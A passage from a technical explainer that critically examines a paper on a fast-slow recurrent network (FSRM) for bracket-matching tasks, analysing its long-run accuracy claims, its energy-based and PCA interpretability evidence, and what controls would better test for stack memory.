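2. A learned readout turns the new state into a summary vector. The summary joins a queue that holds the four most recent summaries, and the oldest one drops out.
3. Layer 2 starts from its own state on the previous token and updates it five times, reading the whole queue each time. It does not read C_s directly.
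4. A second readout and a classifier turn the state of layer 2 into a prediction: one of 30 closing brackets, or `*` for an empty stack.

The queue discards summaries by age, whether or not their brackets have closed, so it is not a stack. If a bracket stays open for more than four tokens, one of the layers must store the bracket's type in its persistent state. Either layer could do this, because a new summary from layer 1 can still carry information about a much older token. The architecture has no push or pop operation and applies the same functions to opening and closing brackets, so any stack-like behaviour must come from training.

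The extra updates make the network slower. On a navigation task with T = 5, the FSRM took roughly three times as long as the Mamba and transformer baselines, partly because those models run on better-optimized software.

### Training and accuracy

Takashiro and colleagues trained the FSRM on 10,000 random Dyck-(30,5) strings of 10 to 40 tokens. They went through the data 30 times in batches of 256 strings, which amounts to roughly 1,200 changes to the weights. They used three random seeds and compared the FSRM with much larger models:

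| Model | How it uses earlier tokens | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| FSRM | Fixed-size state, five updates per token in each layer | 1.41 million |
| Mamba2, a state space model | Fixed-size state, one update per token in each layer | 16.5 million |
| Transformer | Attention to earlier tokens | 21.3 million |
| LSTM | Fixed-size state, one update per token in each layer | 37.1 million |
| Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on the task | Attention to earlier tokens | About 4 billion |

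On random strings of up to 2,560 tokens with a maximum depth of 5, the LSTM and Mamba2 still did reasonably well, while the transformer trained from scratch did not. But random strings are a weak test of long memory because few brackets stay open for long. If a generator opens and closes brackets with equal probability and never exceeds depth 5, a bracket opened on an empty stack closes nine tokens later on average. Brackets opened at greater depth close sooner.

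Takashiro and colleagues therefore designed n-regular runs, which start with a random series of opening brackets and then repeat n openings followed by their n closings. They measured accuracy on 1-regular runs, such as `[()<>{}()`. The first bracket in this string never closes, so a network has to remember it for the whole run.

The LSTM, Mamba2 and the transformer all fell to 50 percent accuracy as the runs grew towards 2,560 tokens, while the FSRM stayed close to 100 percent. At 100,000 tokens, 2,500 times the length of the longest training string, the FSRM was still about 80 percent accurate.

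Like the slightly mismatched counters described earlier, a network that leaks a little information could do well on short strings and fail here. Suppose that each pair of brackets weakens the stored trace of the first bracket by 1 percent. In a 40-token string, an outer pair can enclose 19 other pairs, which would leave 83 percent of the trace. The 1,280 pairs in a 2,560-token run would leave less than 0.0003 percent.

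Takashiro and colleagues also gave three commercial language models, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5.1, a written description of the stack algorithm and asked them to carry it out without tools. The models became less accurate as the strings got longer. This comparison is poor evidence about how the FSRM would compare with current language models, because the models tested date from late 2025 and Takashiro and colleagues picked the FSRM seed that had scored best on long runs.

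### What a 1-regular run demands

The start of a 1-regular run shows which information each answer depends on:

| Token read | Stack contents | Correct answer | Bracket that determines the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{` | `{` | `}` | The one just read |
| `[` | `{[` | `]` | The one just read |
| `(` | `{[(` | `)` | The one just read |
| `)` | `{[` | `]` | The retained `[` |
| `<` | `{[<` | `>` | The one just read |
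| `>` | `{[` | `]` | The retained `[` |

After the repetition begins, half the answers are easy, as in any balanced string, because each is the partner of the bracket just read. The other half are always the same closing bracket, which matches the last opening bracket before the repetition. A network that has forgotten that opening bracket can therefore still score about 50 percent, as the baselines did.

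The FSRM's score of 80 percent can be split in the same way. Takashiro and colleagues do not report this breakdown, but it can be calculated from the design of the test. If the network gets every easy answer right and a fraction h of the hard ones, its overall accuracy is (1 + h)/2, so a score of 0.8 gives h = 0.6, or 60 percent on the hard half. This is the minimum, because any errors on the easy half would mean a higher score on the hard half. For example, 95 percent on the easy half would imply 65 percent on the hard half.

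Guessing among 30 types would give only about 3 percent accuracy on the hard half, so the FSRM often retained the right bracket across 50,000 pairs. If it lost the bracket at a constant rate and never recovered it, 60 percent accuracy at that distance would mean about one loss per 98,000 pairs. Training runs may also have differed widely. If 80 percent is the mean over three seeds, two networks could have scored 95 percent and the third 50 percent.

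The test checks memory over time much more than stack capacity. In the table, `{` lies below the retained bracket and is never the answer again after the next token arrives, so a network could forget it without losing accuracy. More generally, a stack with room for only two entries would get every answer right on a 1-regular run, however many brackets came before the repetition. The lower entry would hold the retained bracket and the upper one the bracket currently opening and closing. The retained type takes 4.9 bits to store, compared with 24.6 bits for the full stack contents in Dyck-(30,5).

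Larger values of n would test more of the stack, since an n-regular run requires the top n + 1 entries. Ending each run by closing all the brackets from the opening series would also help, because each closing would bring a deeper entry to the top and the network's answers would show whether it had kept that entry. Takashiro and colleagues used 5-regular runs to study the hidden state and linear probes to test deeper stacks.

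High accuracy on 1-regular runs is still hard to achieve, since the baselines failed to reach it. The FSRM succeeded, so it cannot be relying only on recent tokens. But the test would not distinguish a full stack from the kind of solution Bernardy proposed for the LSTM, in which the network stores one distant bracket separately.

### Which parts of the network matter

The FSRM differs from the baselines in several ways, including its size, its inner updates and the form of R. To study R, Takashiro and colleagues kept the fast-slow loop and compared 13 versions of its core on the bracket task. They tested AKOrN, Mamba2, LSTM and convolutional cores, each with and without a feed-forward block. The other five cores were a transformer, a transformer with linear attention, an MLP-Mixer, attention alone and a feed-forward network alone.

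All 13 versions had between 1.18 and 1.42 million parameters, so size differences cannot explain much of the variation between them. Takashiro and colleagues tried a range of learning rates for each core and chose among the results by their accuracy on strings like those in training. They compared accuracy on long runs of 1,280 to 2,560 tokens only after making these choices, to avoid favouring a network that happened to do well on the test.

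Only some cores generalized to the long runs, so the loop alone does not guarantee success. Across their tasks, Takashiro and colleagues associate good generalization with two properties of the core. One is a state-dependent transition, meaning the current state affects how the network transforms it. The other is nonlinear mixing of features, in which the network combines the numbers within a vector and passes the result through a nonlinear function, as a feed-forward block does. AKOrN with a feed-forward block has both properties, but they are not unique to it.

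The LSTM baseline had 26 times as many parameters as the FSRM, so the smaller network may have overfitted less. Takashiro and colleagues checked this on a maze task, training networks on 19 × 19 mazes and testing them on 39 × 39 ones. Enlarging the FSRM from 1.16 to 11.39 million parameters did not reduce its accuracy on the larger mazes, which was 69.2 percent for the smallest network and 72.7 percent for the largest.

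They also tested the number of inner updates and the sharing of weights between them, using mazes rather than brackets. On the larger mazes, accuracy improved with more shared-weight updates and reached 61.2 percent with five. Five layers with separate weights reached 50.9 percent, and ten reached 44.5 percent. The size of the advantage is uncertain because results for the separate layers varied widely across three seeds, with standard deviations of 9.8 and 16.4 percentage points.

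These maze results do not show that repeated updates help a network remember brackets. Solving a maze may require several computation steps after each observation, but pushing or popping a bracket takes only one step in the slot encodings described earlier. Repeated updates might instead help by correcting small errors in the state before they accumulate. Training the same two-layer network on Dyck-(30,5) with T = 1 would show how much of its long memory depends on repeated updates.

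## The energy of the hidden state and what it shows about type and depth

The FSRM updates its state five times per token, so one can watch the state react to each bracket and settle before the next. Takashiro and colleagues summarized these changes with an energy-like scalar that combines the hidden state, its couplings and its input. On a test string, the scalar followed bracket type in the network's first layer and stack depth in its second. However, the input contributes directly to the scalar, so a layer with no memory could produce part of this pattern.

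### The AKOrN update

The scalar belongs to AKOrN, the update rule inside the FSRM. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, based this rule on the Kuramoto model, which describes how coupled oscillators fall into step. In that model, each oscillator has an angle θ_i that changes at the following rate:

`dθ_i/dt = ω_i + Σ_j J_ij sin(θ_j − θ_i)`

Without coupling, oscillator i rotates at its own speed, ω_i. A positive coupling J_ij pulls its angle towards that of oscillator j, and a negative coupling pushes it away.

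AKOrN replaces each angle with a unit vector Z_i, so the hidden state is a set of points on a sphere. In the FSRM's bracket network, each of these vectors has four components. One AKOrN update has four steps:

1. Each vector receives a pull, `P_i = C_i + Σ_j J_ij Z_j`, where C_i is the input.
2. The network removes the part of the pull that points along Z_i, which leaves `Proj(P_i) = P_i − (P_i·Z_i) Z_i`. This remainder can turn the vector but not stretch it.
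3. The network adds a rotation, `Ω_i Z_i`. The matrix Ω_i is antisymmetric, so this term always points at right angles to Z_i and turns the vector even when nothing pulls on it.
4. The network multiplies the total by a step size γ, adds it to Z_i and rescales the result to length 1.

Training sets the couplings, the rotations and γ, which starts at 0.1 in the FSRM.

Suppose two vectors start at right angles, as (1, 0) and (0, 1), with J_12 = J_21 = 1 and no input or rotation. With γ = 0.1, the first vector moves to (1, 0.1) and then shrinks to unit length at (0.995, 0.0995), which turns it 5.7 degrees towards the second. The second turns by the same amount towards the first, and further updates bring them together.

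### When the energy must fall

Miyato and colleagues define the energy of such a set of vectors as follows:

`E = −½ Σ_ij J_ij (Z_i·Z_j) − Σ_i C_i·Z_i`

The dot product of two unit vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The first part of E, the coupling term, is therefore low when positively coupled vectors align. The factor of ½ is there because the sum counts each pair twice. The second part, the input term, is low when the vectors align with their inputs.

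Suppose that the couplings are ordinary numbers and that J_ij = J_ji. The slope of E with respect to Z_i is then −P_i, the pull with its sign reversed. The projected pull therefore moves each vector in whichever direction on the sphere lowers E fastest. Without rotation, the energy changes at this rate, which can never be positive:

`dE/dt = −Σ_i |Proj(P_i)|²`

Rotation leaves E unchanged if all the vectors share one rotation, which preserves the angles between them, and if that rotation leaves the inputs fixed (ΩC_i = 0). Miyato and colleagues prove that E cannot rise if all these conditions hold. They extend the proof to matrix couplings, provided, in effect, that applying the couplings and the rotations in either order gives the same result.

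Both proofs treat time as continuous, but a network takes finite steps and can overshoot. When a single vector is close to the direction of its input, each step multiplies the remaining angle by about 1 − γ|C|. The energy therefore rises if γ|C| exceeds 2. At γ = 0.1, this requires an input vector longer than 20.

The FSRM departs from the assumptions of the proof in more basic ways:

| Assumption of the proof | What the FSRM does |
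|---|---|
| The couplings stay fixed | Attention recomputes them from the state at every update |
| J_ij = J_ji | Vector i can attend strongly to vector j while j attends weakly to i |
| All vectors share one rotation | Each vector has its own learned rotation |
| The rotation leaves the input fixed | Nothing in the architecture ensures this |
| The input pulls on each vector directly | The network adds the input to the state before attention |
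| Only the pull and the rotation move the vectors | A small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms the pull first |

Miyato and colleagues say it is unclear whether the energy is a proper one under attention, although it stabilized after several updates in their trained networks. *Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) notes that with differing rotations and asymmetric or matrix couplings, the energy is generally no longer guaranteed to decrease, and that such systems usually have several stable states. A single vector under a fixed input h is an exception, because −Z·h alone is then a valid energy.

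In *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons*, Fanaskov and Oseledets (2025) construct an attention-like coupling that has a proper energy, provided that all vectors share the same rotation. The coupling divides each weight by a sum over all pairs of vectors, so the weight from i to j equals the weight from j to i. Ordinary attention loses this symmetry because it divides by a separate sum for each vector. Fanaskov and Oseledets judge that the original AKOrN architecture performs well but lacks theoretical justification.

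The formula from Takashiro and colleagues also leaves out part of the update. It uses only the attention weights as J, but attention multiplies each vector by a learned matrix, W_V, before applying those weights. If W_V reversed every vector, the update would drive the vectors apart, but the formula gives its lowest values when they are aligned, so its value would rise as the network settled. Takashiro and colleagues call it a pseudo-energy and use it to help visualize the state. Its values can still be informative, but a low value doesn't necessarily mean the state is stable.

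### A two-vector example

The two vectors from before, still with J_12 = J_21 = 1, show what the scalar can miss. Only the first vector receives an input:

| Z_1 | Z_2 | Input to Z_1 | Coupling term | Input term | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | none | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | none | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
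| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The first update takes E from 0 to −0.198, and later ones bring it close to −1 as the vectors align. The last two rows have the same hidden state but different energies because their inputs differ, so a change in E doesn't always reflect a change in the state. The hidden state can also change while E stays constant, as it does between the second and third rows, because both vectors turn together.

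Asymmetric couplings can also move the state without changing the energy. If J_12 = 1 and J_21 = −1, and the vectors again start at right angles, the first vector turns towards the second, which turns away at the same rate. With γ = 0.1, both rotate through a full circle in about 63 updates, and E stays at 0 because the two halves of the coupling term cancel. More generally, any set of couplings is the sum of a symmetric part, (J_ij + J_ji)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (J_ij − J_ji)/2, and only the symmetric part contributes to E.

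### The energy of each layer on a bracket string

Takashiro and colleagues plotted the energy of the hidden state in both layers of the FSRM during a 5-regular run. In layer 1, it spiked when a new token arrived, then settled at a level that depended on the bracket's type and whether it was opening or closing. In layer 2, it varied with stack depth and was largely insensitive to type. They conclude that layer 2 abstracts away from individual tokens and works at a higher structural level.

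The layer-1 pattern could arise without any memory of earlier brackets. When a token arrives, the state has not yet changed, so the immediate jump in E comes entirely from the new input. For example, a layer might have a single vector that turns towards its current input under the plain AKOrN rule, with inputs for `(` and `[` that are at right angles and have lengths 2 and 3. After the layer has fully settled on `(`, its energy is −2. When `[` arrives, E jumps to 0, then falls to −2.77 after five updates with γ = 0.1 and would eventually reach −3. This layer produces both the spike and the type-dependent level while losing the information about the `(`.

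Opening and closing brackets are separate tokens with separate input vectors, so they would also settle at different levels. Type and direction together identify the token just read, which is already in the formula for E. If the level instead depended only on the top of the stack, it would be the same after the second and fourth tokens of `([{}`, because `[` is on top at both points. Layer 1 may well store earlier brackets, but this trace is not evidence that it does.

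Depth is more interesting, because no single token reveals it. But layer 2 reads the queue of layer 1's last four summaries, and on a 5-regular run those four tokens contain a good deal of information about depth. Once the repetition is under way, each ten-token cycle looks like this, with depth measured from the start of the cycle:

| Position in cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
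| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Openings minus closings in last four tokens | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −4 |

A straight line fitted to the bottom row would explain 89 percent of the variance in depth, so an input term that reflected only how many of the last four brackets were openings could appear to track depth. Depth also varies with position in the cycle, so anything else that repeats every ten tokens could produce a similar plot.

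The classifier reads only layer 2, so whenever the network gives the right closing bracket, that layer's state must contain the bracket's type. This is another problem for the conclusion that layer 2 abstracts away from tokens. The scalar is insensitive to type because it doesn't capture all the information in the state. As the second and third rows of the two-vector table suggest, this could happen if the vectors' shared direction encoded type and the angle between them encoded depth. The coupling term would then vary with depth but not with type.

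Takashiro and colleagues support their description with a plot but give no statistic for how much of the variation in energy is explained by depth or type. They also write that these structures are unique to models that generalize to the longer runs, but the figures they cite for this show PCA plots of other networks, not energy traces. The same energy comparison isn't possible for some of those networks, such as the LSTM, because they have no attention weights to use as J. It would be possible for the FSRM variants with attention, including the attention-only core, and for an untrained copy of the network. If an untrained copy showed the same spikes and levels, training could not explain them.

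Plotting the coupling and input terms separately would be an easy first step. The attention weights for each vector add up to 1, so with n unit vectors the coupling term lies between −n/2 and n/2. The input term has no such limit, because the network learns the length of its input vectors, and it could dominate the total. If depth in layer 2 appeared mainly in the coupling term, the result would be better evidence of how the layer arranges its state.

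Even this separation would be incomplete, because the FSRM computes its attention weights from the sum of the state and the input. A cleaner test would record the settled state after each token and recompute E for all the states with one fixed reference input. Any remaining differences between levels would have to come from the states. Running the test on random strings, where the last four tokens predict depth less well than in a regular run, would also allow a proper estimate of how much depth contributes.

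The same ambiguity affects a second task. Takashiro and colleagues plotted the scalar during an episode of DoorKey, a Minigrid game in which an agent that sees only a 7 × 7 area must find a key and unlock a door. The scalar changed around important events, including changes in the agent's view. The view is the network's input, so the input term could change at those moments even if the state did not.

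### Energy and correct answers in Sudoku

Miyato and colleagues did compare the energy with a network's success at a task. They trained an attention-based AKOrN on 9,000 Sudoku boards with 31 to 42 given digits and tested it on 18,000 harder boards with 17 to 34. The vectors for blank squares start in random directions, so the same network can give different answers to the same board. Miyato and colleagues ran each board many times and kept the answer with the lowest energy. The table gives the percentage of harder boards that the network solved:

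| Network | Updates | How the answer was chosen | Boards solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKOrN | 16 | Single run | 16.6% |
| AKOrN | 128 | Single run | 51.7% |
| AKOrN | 128 | Lowest final energy in 100 runs | 74.0% |
| AKOrN | 128 | Lowest energy summed over all updates, in 100 runs | 81.6% |
| AKOrN without rotation | 128 | Single run | 49.6% |
| AKOrN without rotation | 128 | Lowest final energy in 100 runs | 46.8% |

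With more runs per board, accuracy reached 89.5 percent. The main text gives 4,096 runs of 128 updates for this result, while the appendix gives 1,000 runs of 512. Averaging the answers from different runs did not help, so the improvement came from using the energy to choose among them. This is much stronger evidence than a plot, because the energy predicted whether an answer was correct even though correctness was not used to compute it.

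The comparison between runs on the same board was also fairer than the one between brackets. All runs on a board have the same given digits as input, so a difference in energy must come from the state. In a bracket string, the input changes with every token, which may account for part of the difference between two levels.

The link between energy and correctness did not hold in a very similar network without the rotation term. Choosing the lowest energy did not produce the large gain seen with rotation. The result instead fell from 49.6 to 46.8 percent, a small drop compared with the variation between training runs. Miyato and colleagues suggest that rotation keeps the vectors from getting stuck in poor low-energy states.

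The energy was less informative in the network without rotation, although that network satisfies more of the conditions under which the proof shows the energy must fall. Making the couplings symmetric also satisfies more of these conditions, but the symmetrized network solved only 1.4 percent of the harder boards with 16 updates. Whether a scalar tracks something useful in a trained network therefore has to be tested by experiments on that network.

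A similar experiment would be possible with brackets. The FSRM also starts from a random state, so one could run it many times on the same long string and check whether low energy identifies the runs that still retain the right bracket. At 100,000 tokens, the FSRM's accuracy is about 80 percent, so there would be plenty of errors to predict. Takashiro and colleagues do not report such a test.

### The speed of the state

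The AKOrN energy only makes sense for networks with vectors, couplings and inputs of the right kind. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed a scalar that works for any recurrent network. For a network with the update h → F(h, x), it is half the squared distance that the state moves in one step:

`q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|²`

Sussillo and Barak compare q, which is half the squared speed of the hidden state, to the kinetic energy of an object of unit mass. The quantity q is zero only at a fixed point. A fixed point that attracts nearby states can store a memory because small disturbances die away.

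Unlike a true energy, q need not fall as the network runs, so researchers use an optimizer to search for states with lower q near those the network has visited. Repeating the search from many starting states gives fixed points and slow points, where q reaches a minimum above zero. The search can also find unstable fixed points, which the network would almost never reach on its own.

In one example, Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits, each of which an input pulse could set to +1 or −1. They searched from 600 states the network had visited and found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Sixteen were saddles, which attract the state in every direction but one, and the other two had four unstable directions each. They tested the role of a saddle by gradually strengthening an input pulse that switched one bit.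 Stronger pulses brought the state closer to the saddle, until the pulse was strong enough to move the state across to the other memory.

Later researchers applied the method to networks that read text. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) minimized a version of q in LSTMs and other networks trained to classify reviews. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) started its search from 10,000 hidden states. Both set the input to zero to find hidden states the network could maintain when no new word arrived.

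The choice of input matters when searching for fixed points in a bracket network. Sussillo and Barak also analysed a network whose constant input specified which of 51 frequencies to produce, and they found fixed points that existed only while that input was present. The FSRM likewise holds each token's input constant for five updates, so one could search for its fixed points under a particular bracket's input. But five updates may be too few to reach them, and a network that counts openings has to change state when another opening arrives.

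The damped-oscillation counters described earlier illustrate this. In those networks each opening multiplies the distance from a fixed point by about −0.68, so the next opening would move the state by 1.68 times its current distance. Near the fixed point, q for an opening bracket therefore shrinks by a factor of 0.68², or 0.46, with each level of depth:

| Depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
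| q relative to depth 0 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

This scalar is perfectly ordered by depth and does not depend on bracket type, like the one Takashiro and colleagues describe for layer 2, but the network has only a counter.

A more useful test for stack memory would apply the speed function to a whole bracket pair. If F_( and F_) are the updates for an opening bracket and its partner, then `½ |F_)(F_((h)) − h|²` measures how far one pair displaces the state. A network that pops correctly should return to its earlier state, at least after the first pair or two. The FSRM's queue would need two pairs to fill with the repeated tokens. A value of zero would mean that further pairs of that type could never erase the brackets already on the stack.

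An energy close to zero would not be enough to show that a state is at a fixed point, because a state can also stay for a long time near a place that is not one. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, study slow points that form where a pair of fixed points has merged and disappeared. They call such a point a ghost if it attracts the state in every direction except one, along which the state slowly drifts through. In their simplest model, the drift follows `dκ/dt = r + κ²`, where κ is the position along that direction and r is the speed at the ghost. A state that starts at κ = 0 escapes after about π/(2√r) units of time.

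Numerical searches count a point as fixed when its speed is below a threshold. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) required a squared speed below 10⁻¹⁰ (a speed below 0.00001). In the model of Dinc and colleagues, a ghost just under that threshold would hold the state for only about 500 units of time. If each unit were one bracket pair, the memory would last about 1,000 tokens, far longer than the 40-token training strings but less than half of a 2,560-token test.

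## PCA of hidden states and what its trajectories show

A scalar such as the energy reduces each hidden state to one number, while PCA usually keeps two or three, so each state can be plotted as a point and a whole string as a path. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman used PCA to plot a recurrent network's hidden states word by word through sentences with embedded clauses. Takashiro and colleagues made similar plots for the FSRM and found an orderly path related to stack depth. But the bracket string they used repeats every ten tokens, so a network without a stack could also produce an orderly path.

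### From hidden states to a path

Suppose a network passes through n hidden states, h_1 to h_n, on one or more strings. PCA turns them into a plot in four steps:

1. Subtract the average state from every state. This gives the centred states, x_1 to x_n.
2. Compute the covariance matrix, `S = (1/n) Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ`. Its diagonal holds the variance of each unit, and the other entries measure how pairs of units vary together.
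3. Find the eigenvectors of S, which are the directions v_k that satisfy `S v_k = λ_k v_k`, and sort them by λ_k. Each λ_k is the variance of the states along v_k.
4. Project each state onto the leading directions by computing `x_i·v_1`, `x_i·v_2` and so on. These numbers are its coordinates in the plot, and lines between successive tokens turn the points into a path.

The first component is the direction of greatest variance. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible while staying at right angles to the earlier ones (Dyer and Kording, 2023, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*). The share of variance that component k explains is its eigenvalue λ_k divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) describes PCA as compression, since the leading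 components allow the most accurate linear reconstruction of the data. The calculation does not use depth, bracket type or the network's predictions.

A network with two units shows how this can mislead. Its first unit holds the depth, and its second is +1 after an opening bracket and −1 after a closing one. The string `(())` repeats indefinitely:

| Token read | Depth | Hidden state | Centred state | First component | Second component |
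|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.85 | −0.53 |
| `(` | 2 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.38 | 0.32 |
| `)` | 1 | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | −0.85 | 0.53 |
| `)` | 0 | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | −1.38 | −0.32 |

The covariance matrix has variances of 0.5 and 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1.31 and 0.19, so the two components explain 87 and 13 percent of the variance. The first component points along (0.53, 0.85), which mixes the two units. It puts the two states of depth 1 on opposite sides of the plot, although the first unit records depth exactly. If the second unit switched between +0.1 and −0.1 instead, the network would store the same information, but the first component would track depth almost exactly and explain 99 percent of the variance.

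Kobak and colleagues found the same mixing in recordings of 832 neurons from monkeys comparing two vibrations. The first six components explained 69 percent of the variance, but individual components combined the stimulus, the monkey's decision and the passage of time. When they instead constructed one component for the stimulus and one for the decision, the two together explained only 22 or 23 percent, depending on the method, so the variables that interest a researcher may account for little of the variance.

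### The FSRM's path on a regular run

Takashiro and colleagues applied PCA to a 5-regular run. The FSRM with the AKOrN core and a feed-forward block followed an organized path that kept returning to the same states. The other cores and baseline models in their figures followed less coherent paths.

*Thinking While Listening*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the plots in more detail. The run was 2,560 tokens long, or about 256 cycles. Colours marked bracket type in the layer 1 plot and depth in the layer 2 plot, and different symbols marked openings and closings. The layer 2 states separated by depth and by whether the last bracket was opening or closing. Takashiro and colleagues compare the path to a spring. Mamba's states instead formed a diffuse cloud in which the path often crossed itself.

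Takashiro and colleagues print the mean out-of-distribution accuracy beside each path in the supplementary plots, which cover the remaining cores and baselines. If the networks with regular paths also had high accuracy, that would be weak evidence for a stack. Whatever its mechanism, a network that answers correctly throughout a long repeating string must give repeating answers, and the simplest way to do so is to have repeating states.

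People may also disagree when they judge coherence by eye. Researchers could instead compute a score from the full hidden states, not their projections, by dividing the average squared distance between states one cycle apart by the average squared distance between any two states in the run. If every cycle used the same brackets, a path that repeated exactly would score 0, and one with no pattern would score about 1. They could then plot this score against accuracy for all 13 cores.

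The FSRM's path suggests that the state is stable, at least in the directions the plot shows, since 256 cycles would give small errors plenty of time to accumulate and distort the path. But stability over a long run does not by itself show that the network can remember one bracket for a long time. Without an initial series of opening brackets, each bracket closes within nine tokens and the stack is empty at the end of every cycle. With an initial series, the run nests deeper than the training strings but, like a 1-regular run, requires the network to retain only the last bracket of that series.

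### Six states or ten

On a 5-regular run, position in the cycle determines both the depth and whether the last token was an opening bracket. Any network whose response settles into the same period as its input will visit the same ten points repeatedly, and lines between them will form a closed path. If consecutive states are similar, colouring the points by depth will also produce a smooth gradient.

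Two fading memories are enough to produce such a picture. Each unit below keeps a fixed fraction of its previous value, then adds 1 for an opening bracket or subtracts 1 for a closing one. The fast unit keeps 50 percent and the slow unit 90 percent. Once the cycle has settled, they take these values:

| Position in cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
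| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fast unit | 0.06 | 1.03 | 1.52 | 1.76 | 1.88 | −0.06 | −1.03 | −1.52 | −1.76 | −1.88 |
| Slow unit | −1.32 | −0.19 | 0.83 | 1.75 | 2.57 | 1.32 | 0.19 | −0.83 | −1.75 | −2.57 |

The two units trace a loop when plotted against each other. The slow unit alone explains 98 percent of the variance in depth. Yet this network stores no bracket types, and any bracket's effect has shrunk by 99 percent after 44 tokens, even if the bracket is still open.

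Counting the distinct states is more informative than looking for a loop. Suppose that every cycle uses the same single bracket type. A network whose state depends only on the stack has six states, because it passes through depths 1 to 4 on the way up and returns to the same four states on the way down. A clock that merely counts the ten positions has ten. Other mechanisms make their own predictions:

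| What the state depends on | Distinct states | Positions that share a state |
|---|---|---|
| The stack, or depth alone | 6 | 1 and 9, 2 and 8, 3 and 7, 4 and 6 |
| The last four tokens | 8 | 4 and 5, 9 and 10 |
| A clock | 10 | None |
| A stack with separate copies for pushing and popping | 10 | None |

The last row is the slot encoding that Hewitt and colleagues built by hand. It is a real stack, so finding ten states would not prove that a network was using a clock. Finding six would rule out the clock, but a counter that doesn't record bracket types would also produce six.

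The published plot of layer 2 counts against the six-state prediction, because openings and closings at the same depth lie apart, and points that are apart in a projection must also be apart in the full hidden state. A plot with six points would not have settled whether the full states coincided, since two states can share their first two coordinates and differ in the others.

The FSRM's design causes some of the separation between openings and closings. Layer 2 receives the last four summaries from layer 1, which come from four openings at position 4 but from three openings and a closing at position 6. The state could therefore differ between these positions even if part of it held a perfect stack, and the plot cannot distinguish such a state from a clock. The plot could help to rule out a layer that responds only to the last four brackets, because that layer would have the same state at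 depths 4 and 5 at the top of the cycle, and at depths 1 and 0 at the bottom.

Changing the bracket types helps separate these possibilities. Takashiro and colleagues give an example of a 2-regular run whose repeating part begins `[[]](()){{}}`, so the type changes from one cycle to the next. If a 5-regular run followed the same pattern with all 30 types and no initial series, a pure clock would still have ten states, while a network with one state per stack would have 151 (one for the empty stack and five for each type).

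However, each of these cycles uses only one type of bracket, so a network could always give the right answer by storing the current type and a clock or counter, without recording any order. A cycle of five different types, such as `([{<Aa>}])`, where `A` and `a` are another pair, would also require the order.

### Irregular strings as a control

Random strings break the link between depth and position, because the same depth can follow many different sequences. The table below compares a 5-regular run, starting from an empty stack, with long random strings that open and close brackets with equal probability and never exceed depth 5. It gives the share of the variance in depth that a straight line explains for each quantity:

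| Quantity | 5-regular run | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Openings minus closings in the last four tokens | 89% | 29% |
| Slow fading memory, which keeps 90% per token | 98% | 68% |
| Exact counter | 100% | 100% |

Depth has the same variance, 2.25, in both kinds of string, so a narrower range of depths does not explain the drop. The fading memory still does fairly well on random strings because most brackets close soon after they open. A convincing control would therefore include strings in which some brackets stay open for a long time while the depth above them rises and falls irregularly.

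The results also depend on which strings are used to find the components. If a network has only ten distinct states on a regular run, those states span at most nine directions after centring. Nine components are therefore enough to explain all the variance, however many directions the network uses on other strings. As a control, researchers should find the components on one set of random strings and plot a second set in the same directions.

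Demixed PCA, developed by Kobak and colleagues, is designed to separate variables that ordinary PCA mixes. It first averages the data over all but the variables of interest to isolate the part that depends on each, then finds components that reconstruct each part separately. For brackets, the variables could be depth, the type of bracket on top of the stack, and whether the last token was an opening bracket.

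This method needs data in which the variables vary at least partly independently. It could not separate depth from position on a regular run, where each position has only one depth. Random strings contain most combinations of depth, type and direction, but the last bracket is always a closing one at depth 0 and an opening one at depth 5.

### Oscillations that come from PCA

Even irregular strings can produce plots with regular curves, because PCA tends to find waves in smooth data. Maxwell Shinn demonstrated this tendency in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). Dyer and Kording explain in their commentary that the effect occurs with signals that change smoothly, or with brief signals that have the same shape but occur at different times. The components oscillate even if no signal does, so plotting one against another can give a regular curve.

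Similarly, methods designed to find rotations can find them in data that contain none, as Dyer and Kording point out about jPCA.

Random movement can have the same effect. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that takes independent random steps in a space with many more dimensions than the number of steps. Their interest was in how a network's weights move during training, but the mathematics applies to any such path. After n steps, the position along component k at time t follows a cosine curve, and the component explains a fixed share of the variance:

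`position ∝ cos(πkt/n)`

`share of variance = 6/(π²k²)`

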